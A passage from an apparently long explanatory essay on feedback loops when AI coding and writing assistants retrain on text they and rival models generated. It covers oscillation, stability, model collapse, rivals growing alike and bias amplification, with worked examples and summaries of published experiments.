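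Even at L = 14 the swings have some order. After the first rounds, the weight alternates between values above and below 0.7, because the formula forces it to once it is between 0.297 and 0.994. This alternation rules out a cycle that repeats every three rounds, which the proof needs to derive chaos. The proof therefore applies only at higher influence, although a system can also be chaotic without such a cycle.

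Halving the learning rate to 0.025 would raise the stability limit on L from 8.5 to about 18, so the models with L = 14 would settle. Full retraining, which takes the largest step, would turn a deviation d from 0.7 into −L·d in one round, so it is stable only if L is below 1.

The assistants' combined influence on a shared corpus is limited, because the vendors' market shares add up to 1 and assistants cannot write more than the whole corpus. If each new learner instead added a fixed amount of influence, L would grow with the number of learners, and any fixed learning rate would eventually be too high. In the library example, the frequency of library A in the corpus moves by half a point when all the assistants move by one point. It would have to move by more than eight points to reach the simulation's limit.

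### Why the direction of the feedback matters

The weights swing because of the minus signs in the outcome equation. A learner that puts more weight on a feature pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, so it gives that feature less weight when it retrains on the next round of data. Predictions are also self-defeating in the textbook example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, since a prediction above one half produces the outcome 0 and a lower one produces 1.

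If the same simulation used plus signs instead, the feedback would be self-reinforcing, and strong feedback would lead to lock-in instead of chaos. For L = 14, a small deviation from 0.7 would grow by a factor of 3.73 per round and stay on the same side. Learners that started at 0.2 would end with all their weight on the second feature, and learners that started at 0.8 would end with all of it on the first.

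Hardt gives the general rule for one learner whose data respond in proportion to its predictions. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by a feedback coefficient β:

- If β is between 0 and 1, the model approaches the stable point from one side.
- If β is above 1, it runs away in one direction.
- If β is between −1 and 0, it alternates around the stable point with shrinking swings.
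- If β is below −1, the swings grow.

Copying through a corpus is mostly self-reinforcing, and in the library example the coefficient is the loop gain, +0.4. The chaos theorem and the alternating example therefore do not carry over directly to coding and writing assistants, but only as long as users' reactions do not outweigh the copying. This is an inference from the definitions, since neither result concerns assistants.

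Copying alone can still produce swings if vendors do not all draw on the same data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) records who affects whom in a matrix, and one of its examples is a ring in which each learner responds only to its neighbour. Suppose three vendors form such a ring and each passes on 80 per cent of a habit. If vendor 1 starts to use library A 10 points more often, the increase is 8 points when it reaches vendor 2, 6.4 at vendor 3, and 5.1 when it returns to vendor 1. Vendor 1's habit would disappear and come back three rounds later, although every link is self-reinforcing. These pulses die out whenever the links pass on less than the whole habit. They cannot arise in a fully shared corpus, because every vendor receives the same mixture at once.

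### What could reverse it

Filtering is the most obvious candidate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a survey of research on models that train on generated data, describes proposals to identify generated material by watermark and remove it. Such a filter weakens the feedback but doesn't reverse it, since even a perfect filter would only bring the loop gain to zero. If the vendors in the library example removed 80 per cent of the assistant-written code, assistants' share of the code would fall from a half to a sixth and the loop gain from 0.40 to 0.13.

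A filter that removes files based on style could have a larger effect, because it would also remove human work that resembles an assistant's. Suppose a vendor notices that assistants favour library A and drops every file that uses it. Its next model learns from files that use B, so B becomes a sign that an assistant wrote the file. If the vendor then drops files that use B instead, the following model returns to A. This hypothetical filter reproduces the 0, 1, 0, 1 pattern exactly.

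Users who tire of an assistant's style would also react against it. Suppose that whenever the assistants' average rate of using library A rises by one point, programmers working unaided use it c points less. The loop gain in the example becomes 0.4 × (1 − c), which is negative when c exceeds 1, but swings keep growing only if c exceeds 3.5. Programmers could react that strongly over a narrow range, for instance if many of them dropped a phrase as soon as readers began to associate it with AI. But a rate cannot fall below zero or rise above one, so the swings would eventually stop growing.

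A vendor that deliberately avoids its rivals' habits also adds negative feedback, because its own rates fall when theirs rise.

Under Hardt's model, three releases may be enough to tell which effect dominates. When nothing else changes, the ratio of an assistant's second change to its first equals the feedback coefficient. In the library example, the vendors' average went from 0.800 to 0.680 and then to 0.632, so the changes are −0.120 and −0.048 and the ratio is 0.4. A negative ratio would mean that the feedback was self-defeating.

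The data also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data that come partly from a source the models do not affect. If this source supplies a share α of the data, it multiplies the strength of the feedback by 1 − α. But if the source changes, the stable point moves and the models have to follow it. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining tracks the stable point well if it moves slowly but may track it badly if it jumps around. Hardt adds that an environment with a regular cycle draws the models into a cycle of the same length, even if the feedback is weak. If programmers take up and abandon a library every few years, all the assistants could therefore swing together even if the retraining loop is stable.

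### Stable points that are hard to find

Above the threshold ρ = 1, a stable point may exist but be impractical to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one just above the threshold is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. Finding a stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is one of the hardest problems in the class.

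The proof disguises a known hard problem as retraining. Take a rule F that assigns a direction to every point of a many-dimensional cube, and suppose the task is to find a point where the opposite direction, −F, is zero or only pushes against the cube's walls. Anagnostides and colleagues let the data respond to a model x with

z = x − cF(x),

where c is small, and give the learner the loss ½‖x − z‖². Such a learner wants to match z, and it stops moving only at a point that solves the original problem. Because c is small, the data nearly copy the model, and ρ is barely above 1. The result holds even if F is linear apart from a constant. For a required accuracy of ε, the hard cases begin by ρ = 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for an accuracy of 0.001. A learner that accepts a cruder answer meets hard cases only further above the threshold.

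Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any method that explores the feedback loop only by retraining needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A better retraining schedule therefore can't be a general remedy.

Both results concern the worst case, so a particular loop above the threshold may still settle quickly. The hard cases are relevant to assistants because they involve near-perfect copying, but the copying in the library example, with a loop gain of 0.4, is far from perfect.

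### Stability across many models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by weakening the requirement. They replace the single stable model with a mixture, from which the learner draws a model at random for each prediction. A vendor could do this by answering each request with a randomly chosen past release. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

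Any no-regret algorithm yields such a mixture. Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss over T rounds and the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by T, shrinks to zero even when an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model. The proof has three steps:

1. Treat the world's response to each model as the opponent's move. The regret guarantee then holds no matter how the data depend on the models.
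2. The guarantee concerns the data that the learner happened to observe, whereas stability concerns the average over all data that each model could have produced. The differences between the two average out to zero, because each observation is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model causes.
3. Divide by T. The equal mixture of all T models is then stable up to an error of regret/T.

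With several players, each receives only a sequence of losses, which already includes its rivals' influence. The same proof therefore works for any number of players and any strength of feedback. The result is a mixture over joint histories that keeps all the models from the same round together.

Refitting to the entire history is a no-regret algorithm for strongly curved losses. For the library example's loss, ½(x − z)², with one new observation per round, Farina and Perdomo bound the error after T rounds by (ln T + 1)/(2T). The bound is 0.10 after 20 rounds, or ten years of retraining twice a year, which is large for a loss that cannot exceed 0.5. After 200 rounds it is 0.016.

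A mixture of models can be stable even if the assistants switch between them forever. For example, all the assistants might use library A 90% of the time in odd rounds and 10% of the time in even rounds, with the corpus following them perfectly. Each model then matches the frequency in its own round's data, whereas any fixed model would miss it in at least half of the rounds. The mixture therefore meets the definition of stability, even though users see the recommended library change with every release. Ordinary retraining would not start such a cycle in this corpus, however.

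Mahrous and Di Pietro seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Retraining converges if the spectral radius of their matrix is below 1. For values slightly above 1, they construct systems in which every learner that relies only on its own information, whatever its retraining rule, accumulates excess loss in proportion to time for roughly the first 1/(radius − 1) rounds.

Both results are correct because they measure loss against different standards. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare each model with the best response to that round's data, and Farina and Perdomo compare the whole history with the best fixed model. Suppose a learner in the alternating example always predicts one half. The outcome is 1 every time, and the squared loss is 0.25. Predicting 1 would have fitted those data perfectly, but if the learner switched to 1, the outcome would become 0.

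Mixtures are also hard to use in practice because the original method needs many deployments to reach high accuracy. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number for a single learner to about d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted error. They also prove that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. A model with a billion parameters would still need billions of deployments, so vendors could not use the method. Their other main result is that when feedback is weak (ρ is at most 1), averaging the parameters of a slightly stricter kind of mixture gives a single stable model, so a learner does not need to randomise.

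### Keeping old data

In the alternating example, a learner that trains only on the latest data never settles. If it trains on the whole history instead, its models approach one half:

| Round | Model | Outcome it causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 |

Each model is the average of all earlier outcomes. Those outcomes keep flipping between 0 and 1, but each new one moves the average less than the one before. The squared loss falls from 1 per round towards 0.25, the lowest any single model can achieve here.

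Old data help for a reason that applies well beyond this example. Suppose the feedback is self-defeating, so that a model's departure from the stable rate causes an opposite departure, g times as large, in newly written text. If vendors keep a share k of the old corpus in each round, one round multiplies the departure by

k − (1 − k)g.

With g = 1.5 and no old data, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. If half of the corpus is old, the factor is −0.25 and the swings quickly die out. Half is enough to make them die out for any g below 3, and nine tenths is enough for any g below 19.

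For self-reinforcing feedback, the sign of the second term changes and the factor becomes k + (1 − k)g. With g = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the factor is 1.25, so the models still run away, but more slowly. Keeping a fixed share of old data can therefore stop an oscillation but only slow a runaway.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove a more general version for a single learner. Under their assumptions, retraining on the latest data is guaranteed to converge only if a measure of feedback strength is below 1. Training on an equal mixture of the last two rounds raises this limit to about 1.155. They also simulate a lender whose applicants change their data after a rejection, and measure how much each model's loss changes once the applicants respond. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change,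 especially early on. Longer histories reduced it further, but by less and less.

Public repositories keep most of their old files, and Vu and colleagues found that developers of three model families reused some older data at each update. Both facts make lasting oscillation less likely. A vendor that trained mostly on recent code would lose some of this protection.

### Replacing or accumulating data in model collapse

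The choice between replacing and accumulating data also arises in research on model collapse, the degradation of generative models that train repeatedly on generated data. According to Xie and Hu, common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and the output grows more uniform. Hardt cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on how models degenerate in such loops, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for the finding that accumulated real data can stabilise them.

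Chance alone is enough to cause collapse, even if the data do not counteract the models. Suppose a vendor trains only on N files from its own previous model, which uses library A at rate p. The sample will contain slightly too many or too few files with A, and the next model will reproduce the error, so its rate has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Errors accumulate from round to round until the rate reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. According to Xie and Hu, a language model in a loop without real data ends with a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original probability. An assistant that initially used A 70 per cent of the time would thus have a 70 per cent chance of ending up using only A.

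Accumulation limits the damage because each new batch is a smaller share of the corpus. If the vendor starts with N human-written files and adds N generated ones per round, the second generated batch makes up a third of the corpus when it is added, the third a quarter, and so on. Over infinitely many rounds, the variances of the resulting errors add up to at most 0.65 × p(1 − p)/N, which is less than the variance from a single round of replacement.

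Hardt's 2026 results describe the deterministic part of the process. With unlimited data and an exact fit, a model that trains only on its own output does not change. If each round's data contain a fixed share of new human-written text, however small, the model converges to the human distribution. It still converges if that share shrinks over time, as long as the shares of all rounds add up to infinity.

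Under these conditions, keeping old files would damp an oscillation or limit random drift, but the generated text in them would also preserve the first models' biases. Suppose every round adds equal amounts of human-written and generated text. If vendors train only on the newest text, an initial bias falls below a tenth of its original size after four rounds. If they keep everything, and the initial corpus was as large as one round's additions, this takes about 127 rounds.

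Xie and Hu are less optimistic about how much a small amount of human-written data helps. They report in their review that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and that mixing it with human-written data is safe only below limits that depend on the task. Hardt's analysis omits sampling error and imperfect fitting, which Xie and Hu count among the causes of collapse, so it cannot show how much human-written text a real assistant needs.

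## The case that rival assistants grow alike

In the library example, one round of retraining cut the gap between the two assistants from 20 percentage points to four. Whether the feedback loop makes rivals more alike depends on what the assistant-written code displaces. If it displaces human-written public code, as it does in the example, the gap is unaffected because the vendors share that code too. But if the vendors deleted all assistant-written code without replacing it, private data would make up a third of each training set instead of a fifth, and the assistants would use A at rates of 0.633 and 0.567, a gap of 6.7 points. By this comparison, the shared human-written code removes 13.3 of the original 20 points and the assistants' output removes another 2.7.

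### How a rival's private data get in

Vu and colleagues developed a theory for the case in which generated text displaces private and public data alike. Each of K vendors trains its first model on private data and on human-written public data. At every later update, it mixes these same data with text that all K models have just generated. The share of generated text is α, and β is the private share of the human-written part:

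| Training data | Weight | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Private | (1 − α)β | 0.2 |
| Public, human-written | (1 − α)(1 − β) | 0.4 |
| Generated by all the vendors' models | α | 0.4 |

The library example thus has α = 0.4 and β = 1/3.

The theory covers linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Least-squares fitting has an exact formula, so each set of models follows from the last:

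θₜ = P·d + Q·(θₜ₋₁ + noise).

Here θₜ lists the parameters of all the vendors' models, and d lists the estimates that each private data set and the public data would give on their own. P and Q hold the weights of the human-written and the generated data. The noise arises because the models generate only a finite random sample. Given the human-written data, the models have mean Mₜd and variance Cₜ, where

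Mₜ = P + QMₜ₋₁ and Cₜ = Q(σ²S⁺ + Cₜ₋₁)Qᵀ.

σ² is the noise in a single generated example, and S⁺ gets smaller as the models generate more of them.

Each vendor has its own rows in M, which give the weight of every data source in its model. A rival's private data start with a weight of zero, but after one update the weight is positive, even though no vendor has seen those data. In the library example, vendor 1's first model would be one third private data and two thirds public code. After the update, 26.7 per cent of it comes from vendor 1's private data, 6.7 per cent from vendor 2's, and the rest from public code. Vu and colleagues define homogenization as all vendors having identical rows, so that their models have the same mean. The example moves towards that state but never reaches it, because vendor 2's private data keep a weight of 26.7 per cent in vendor 2's own model.

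The process settles if the spectral radius of Q is below 1. Vu and colleagues prove that this condition holds for every α below 1 if the generated examples cover the features in suitable proportions. At α = 1, no human-written data re-enter, and the variance grows by the same amount in every round.

With a single parameter, equal amounts of data and no noise, the average of the vendors' models stays where it began, and each model keeps a fraction 1 − α of its initial distance from that average. Noise doesn't separate the models, because in this setup they all train on the same generated examples.

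### When mixing beats training alone

Growing alike can make every model better. In the part of the theory that measures accuracy, all human-written data follow one true rule, and vendors differ only in what their data cover. Any disagreement between two models is then an error in at least one of them, and averaging reduces that error.

Take four vendors that estimate one number from private data alone (β = 1), with independent errors of equal size. In every round, each generates as many examples as it has private ones. In the long run, the formulas give each model a mean squared error of

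0.75(1 − α)² + 0.25/(1 − α²),

where 1 is the error from training alone.

| Share of generated data, α | Error peculiar to one vendor | Error common to all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Moderate mixing roughly halves the error. If the vendors openly pooled their private data, the error would be 0.25, so they get much of the benefit of pooling without exchanging anything. Above α = 0.86, the accumulated sampling noise outweighs the gain and each vendor would do better alone. The whole improvement comes from smaller errors in the first column, which also measures how far the vendors' models differ. In this setting, the models become more accurate only by becoming more alike.

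Vu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger calculation, with four vendors, 15 parameters and data that constrained only five directions. Small to moderate values of α gave better results than training without generated data, and the improvement was larger when more of the human-written data were private.

Mixing can also supply a skill that a vendor's own data never exercise. Suppose the correct value of some parameter is 1. Vendor 1's private data show this, but vendor 2 has no data on the matter and starts at 0. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, vendor 2's next value is the average of both models' last values, and vendor 1's lies halfway between that average and 1:

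| Round | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Vendor 1 gets worse at first, because half of the generated data come from a model without the skill. Both vendors then approach the correct value, because vendor 1's private data are the only fixed reference in the system.

These benefits depend on there being a single truth. If vendor 1's private code uses library A more often because its customers' systems are built on A, the difference from vendor 2 is not an error, and the same averaging makes vendor 1's assistant worse for its users. Both cases must be common for coding assistants. A rival's output may correct a misunderstanding of how a library works, but it may also erode a legitimate house style.

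### Three language models and three subjects

Vu and colleagues tested the theory on copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Facebook with 350 million parameters. They chose it because its original training data are public. In the main experiment, each of three copies had its own private dataset: SciQ (physics, chemistry and biology questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or ARC (school science questions). BookCorpus, a collection of books, was the public data.

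The experiment ran for 15 generations. In each one, the models completed prompts from their own private subjects, and the completions went into a common pool. Each model then trained for 100 steps on 12,500 examples, drawn from private, public and generated data in proportions set by α and β, which each took the values 0, 0.5 and 1. After every generation, the researchers measured each model's loss on all the subjects, including its rivals'.

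Without generated data, model 1 had a loss of around 3 on model 2's subject, compared with around 2 for model 2 itself. With generated data in the training mixture, model 1's loss fell to around 2. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, this drop is like going from a choice among about 20 equally likely next tokens to a choice among about seven. These figures seem to describe a supplementary run with two models, because the passage compares each model only with "the other model". The paper reports similar behaviour for the three-model run, without separate figures, and adds that the two science models helped each other when the mixture included private data.

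The result supports both halves of the theory, since models improved on subjects missing from their own data and their performance converged. But equal loss is limited evidence that the models grew alike, because two assistants can be equally good at a task and still write different code for it, and the experiment compared only scores. The prompts may also have contributed to the result. They came from the private data sets, so if they stayed attached to the completions, each model saw real questions from its rivals' subjects. A vendor that scrapes a public repository sees the accepted code but usually not the request behind it.

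The design also leaves out new human writing, so the mixture contains only the original data and generated data. Vu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory. Fresh human-written code would lower α in a real corpus, but it would not necessarily stop rivals from growing alike, because they would all scrape it.

### Several models or one

A different experiment suggests that the benefits of a rival's output grow over time. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and then generated continuations of that text. They shuffled all the continuations together, divided them equally among the copies and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models by perplexity on held-out original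 text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

One model with all the data did best at the start, and sixteen models did worst because each had only a sixteenth of the text. The single model then quickly got worse while the sixteen improved. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity, both for OPT-125m and for GPT-2. With a larger version of OPT, the best number of models after ten rounds rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number.

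Hodel and West attribute this to how much a model can learn from a given text. A model's own output mostly repeats what the model already contains, whereas the output of a rival trained on other material may preserve something the model has lost. A second cause is that each model in a large group trains on less text per round, which limits the damage once the text has become poor. The experiment varies both factors at once, although follow-up tests indicated that the amount of training data alone could not explain the results.

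"Diversity" in this experiment is the number of separately trained models, which the researchers set at the beginning. It does not measure how different the models still are after ten rounds on a shuffled pool. The results are therefore consistent with the models growing more alike, since models can benefit from one another's differences even as the exchange reduces those differences.

### How the pattern of links sets the limit

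Wei and colleagues also used their network model to derive a limit on how much variety can survive at a fixed point. They describe each model by an average feature of its output, fᵢ. In the library example this would be the rate of using A. Call the same feature of model i's human-written data hᵢ. If every model reproduces its training mixture exactly, then

fᵢ = (hᵢ + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ) / (1 + λ),

where λ is again the relative weight of generated data and wᵢⱼ is model j's share of the generated data that model i receives. Each model is thus a compromise between its own human-written data and its suppliers' output. When the links are symmetric and λ is the same for everyone, this leads to the bound

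output variance ≤ data variance / (1 + λμ₂)².

The variances measure how far the models, or their human-written data, differ from one another. The number μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of I − W, where W is the table of shares wᵢⱼ. It is zero if the network falls into separate parts and rises as the connections between parts get stronger. With equal amounts of generated and human-written data (λ = 1), the bound gives:

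| Source of each model's generated data | μ₂ | Variance that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own output | 0 | 100% |
| 90% from its own pair, 10% from another pair | 0.2 | 69% |
| One pool with equal shares | 1 | 25% |
| Only the output of its single rival | 2 | 11% |

For the common pool, the 25 per cent figure is exact if the models reproduce their training mixtures. All models receive the same generated data, which cancels out when any two are compared, leaving the difference in their human-written data divided by 1 + λ. The theory of Vu and colleagues gives the same result, because 1/(1 + λ) equals 1 − α. Unequal market shares do not change it, because a dominant vendor pulls the whole group towards its own habits without changing the gaps between vendors.

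Each pair in the table could be two vendors that serve the same programming community, with a different community for each pair. Differences within a pair shrink by half, but the difference between the pairs shrinks by only a sixth. Assistants could therefore become nearly interchangeable within each community while still differing between communities.

The last row shows that two models grow more alike when each trains on the other's output than when both draw on a shared pool. A vendor that draws on a pool gets some of its own output back, which helps keep its model distinct. In an example from Wei and colleagues, two models have human-written data centred on 1 and −1, and each trains on the other's output. They settle at 1/3 and −1/3.

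The paper also gives a more general bound for networks with asymmetric links or imperfect models. Only the special case establishes that variety shrinks, because the general bound's multiplier is never below two, which allows the models to differ more than their human-written data do.

### Four image generators with different classes

To test the prediction, Wei and colleagues gave four image generators different parts of CIFAR-10. One model had photographs from all ten classes, the second had cats and deer, the third had dogs and frogs, and the fourth had horses, ships and trucks. They then retrained the models in the four network arrangements from the stability experiment. They passed each model's images through an image-recognition network, averaged the resulting features, and measured the distance between the models' averages.

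Differences generally shrank as the share of generated images rose, and they shrank faster in the ring with strong links than in the one with weak links, which agrees with the theory. The experiment provides weaker evidence about which network shape preserves the most variety, because the main text describes the fourth arrangement as less densely connected than the rings, while an appendix describes it as fully connected. Variety fell more slowly in that arrangement, which supports the prediction about dense networks under one description and counts against it under the other.

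The isolated models' measured diversity, by contrast, did not fall as they trained on more generated images. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability. Each model was deteriorating in its own way, so their outputs grew less alike without any of them specialising in something useful. The same happened in experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, where high diversity came with large variation between repeated runs. Growing distance between two assistants can therefore reflect deterioration, so it should be measured alongside quality.

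A shrinking distance is just as ambiguous. If the model that had only cats and deer starts to produce trucks, it has become more like its rivals, but it has also learned something. And because the measure compares averages, the distance between two models would be zero even if one always produced a blend and the other alternated between extremes.

Images are also an easy test case for convergence, because a blurred mixture of two photographs is still an image. Half of one programming interface joined to half of another usually fails to run. Assistants' solutions to a single coding task may therefore not blend gradually, although how often the assistants choose each complete solution can still converge.

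### Whether the gap closes completely

In the library example, the gap stays at four points because each vendor returns to its private data at every update. If vendors don't do this, the gap can disappear. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *LLM Web Dynamics* for a simplified system of statistical models that all learn from one growing pool of data. The models begin with different mixtures of the same components, and the distance between their mixtures tends to zero.

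They also ran a version with three chat models: Llama 3.1 from the United States, a DeepSeek model from China and a Mistral model from France. The pool began with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrencies, seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin and added one of them to the pool. Over 60 rounds, a combined measure of the distances between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to around 5. Each model's own answers also became nearly identical to one another.

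These models read the posts as part of the prompt, and their parameters stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows how quickly models can converge when they read the same material, but it is weaker evidence of what they would retain from training on it. The pool also grew tenfold, so by the end each model read about 100 posts instead of ten. Some of the convergence may come from that growth, because two large random samples from one pool resemble each other more than two small ones do, whoever wrote the posts.

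Differences in architecture, private data and fine-tuning would probably keep real assistants from becoming identical. Wang and colleagues expect the distance between chat models to settle at a small value, not necessarily zero, that reflects built-in differences. Scale could matter too, but these experiments were too small to show much about its effect. Hodel and West put the leading models at trillions of parameters, thousands of times more than the models retrained in these studies.

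### Users who choose what survives

None of the retraining experiments in this section includes users who accept some outputs and reject others. Zhang and colleagues show that when two models interact, the influence of one user group's choices can weaken or even reverse as it passes through the other model.

In the library example, how users' choices affect the similarity between the two assistants depends on where those choices are recorded. If programmers accept A more readily than B, the public corpus will contain more of A. Both vendors train on that corpus with the same weight, so both assistants move towards A and the gap stays at four points. This holds even if the two vendors' customers have opposite tastes, as long as their choices reach the vendors only through public code.

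Private records of those choices can make the assistants less alike. Meta's documentation for Llama 4, which Vu and colleagues quote, lists people's interactions with Meta AI among the training data, and a rival cannot scrape these. Suppose vendor 1's customers favour A and vendor 2's favour B, and their choices shift the rate in vendor 1's private data from 0.9 to 1.0 and the rate in vendor 2's from 0.7 to 0.6. The gap between the assistants would double to eight points, even though the public corpus and its weight stayed the same.

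## The case that the loop magnifies shared biases

In the library example, the loop raises the two assistants' average but doesn't change the gap between them. The average settles at 0.60, ten points above the human rate of 0.50. If people had written all the public code, the average would settle at 0.56, six points above.

To see where the other four points come from, let d be the average departure from the human rate. Each round of retraining changes it to

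new d = (1 − a)(p − h) + as · d,

where p is now the average rate in the vendors' private data. The first term, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, is the bias that the private data add in every round. The second term is the part of the previous bias that returns through the corpus. Over many rounds, the departure adds up to

0.06 + 0.024 + 0.0096 + … = 0.06 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.10.

The loop therefore multiplies a shared bias by 1/(1 − as), which is 1.67 here. This factor does not include the number of vendors, so if ten vendors with the same average private rate split the market equally, their average would still end up ten points too high.

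Competition keeps the loop from magnifying the vendors' biases when those biases point in opposite directions. Suppose library A occurs at a rate of 0.7 in vendor 1's private data and 0.3 in vendor 2's. If each vendor trained on human-written code and only its own assistant's output, the loop would magnify each assistant's bias from 0.04 to 0.067. In a shared corpus the two biases cancel, so each assistant stays 0.04 from the human rate.

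The factor rises steeply as assistants write more of the corpus:

| Assistant-written share, s | Amplification factor | Average departure | Average rate of library A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 2.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Even in the last row, the average reaches only 0.80, the rate in the private data. Plain copying gives the private data more influence and human-written public code less, but it cannot push the assistants beyond the rates in both. That happens only if some step in the loop adds its own bias, as models can when they generate text and users can when they choose what to keep.

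### Models that favour the likeliest answer

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the single-model version of this result. In its example, photographs of women in healthcare could equally show a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the human labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label calls every new photograph "nurse", and once users publish those labels, the next training set contains an even larger share of "nurse" labels. A model that samples in proportion to its data picks "nurse" two thirds of the time and leaves the balance unchanged.

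In their general setting, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that the bias of each new model differs from the bias of its training data by at most δ, and that this error doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then never departs from the human level by more than

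δ · (m + k)/m.

The expression 1/(1 − as) is the amplification factor from the library example in different notation. For a vendor that trains only on the corpus, a is 1 and s approaches k/(m + k), so the expression approaches (m + k)/m. The factor is 5 if models supply 80 per cent of the new labels and 2 if they supply half.

How much bias accumulates therefore depends mainly on δ, which varied widely in the paper's experiments. In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model wrote 80 per cent of the labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier always gave its most likely answer, but classifiers that fit their training data very closely still tend to reproduce the proportions of the labels in that data.

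In the second experiment, which used photographs of activities such as cooking, the loop exaggerated the gender stereotypes already in the data. In categories where about 70 per cent of the human labels were "female", the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when most labels were model-written and 95 per cent when half were. In categories where most labels were "male", the predictions became more male.

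Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its own sentence completions. They compared beam search, which looks for the most probable text, with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likelier words. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The rise under beam search was larger than the theoretical limit, probably because the model's error later exceeded the δ they had estimated from the first round.

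The original text was toxic 23 per cent of the time, and the first model's completions were toxic 14.5 per cent of the time. As the loop continued, the rate fell to 11.5 per cent under beam search and did not change under sampling. So a loop that favours the most likely answer can also magnify a model's departure from the original text when that departure is an improvement.

A moderate preference for likely answers has a large effect in the library example. Suppose each assistant squares the odds of library A in its training data, so that odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1. For a single choice, this corresponds to running a language model at a temperature of one half, which makes its output less random. Feedback then raises the average rate of library A from 0.62 to about 0.84, which is higher than its rate in the human-written code or its average rate in the private data.

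If the assistants always suggested the more frequent library, they would suggest only the one they started with. Even if that were B, and their private data favoured A, their own output would keep B in the majority.

### Later tests on language models

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied political slant in news writing. Each generation of a model wrote continuations of real news articles, and the next generation trained on 5,000 of them. To imitate readers who leave a service that suits them badly, the researchers cut the share of left-leaning prompts from 40 to 22 per cent over three generations. A classifier then measured how many of the model's continuations leaned right on a balanced test set, where an unbiased model would score about 0.5. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters,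 the scores were:

| Training data | Starting point of each update | Generation 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Previous model | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 |
| Real articles | Previous model | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Generated | Original model | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Real articles | Original model | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

The prompts shifted in the same way for real and generated text, so the shift alone accounts for about four of the 15 points in the first row. Most of the rise came from training on generated text. The rise was smaller when each update restarted from the original model, presumably because the bias could then build up only in the data, not also in the parameters.

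These models generated their training text by ordinary sampling, which kept bias stable in the earlier finding, but here no human-written continuations entered after the first generation. With m at zero, Taori and Hashimoto's limit is infinite, and even small errors can add up. When Wang, Cai and colleagues kept the original articles and all later text in the training set, the slant still grew, but more slowly.

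One additional experiment comes closer to a shared corpus. A small Qwen model trained on a mixture in which Llama 3.1 had written half of the text, though Llama did not train on Qwen's output in return. Qwen's score still rose from 0.616 to 0.718, so the second source did not prevent the drift. The experiment cannot show whether that source slowed it.

The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs, the score fell from 0.631 to 0.613. The researchers picked the better output by fluency alone, without regard to politics. In a test on mathematics problems, the performance gap between easy and hard problems narrowed over the generations because the models got worse at both.

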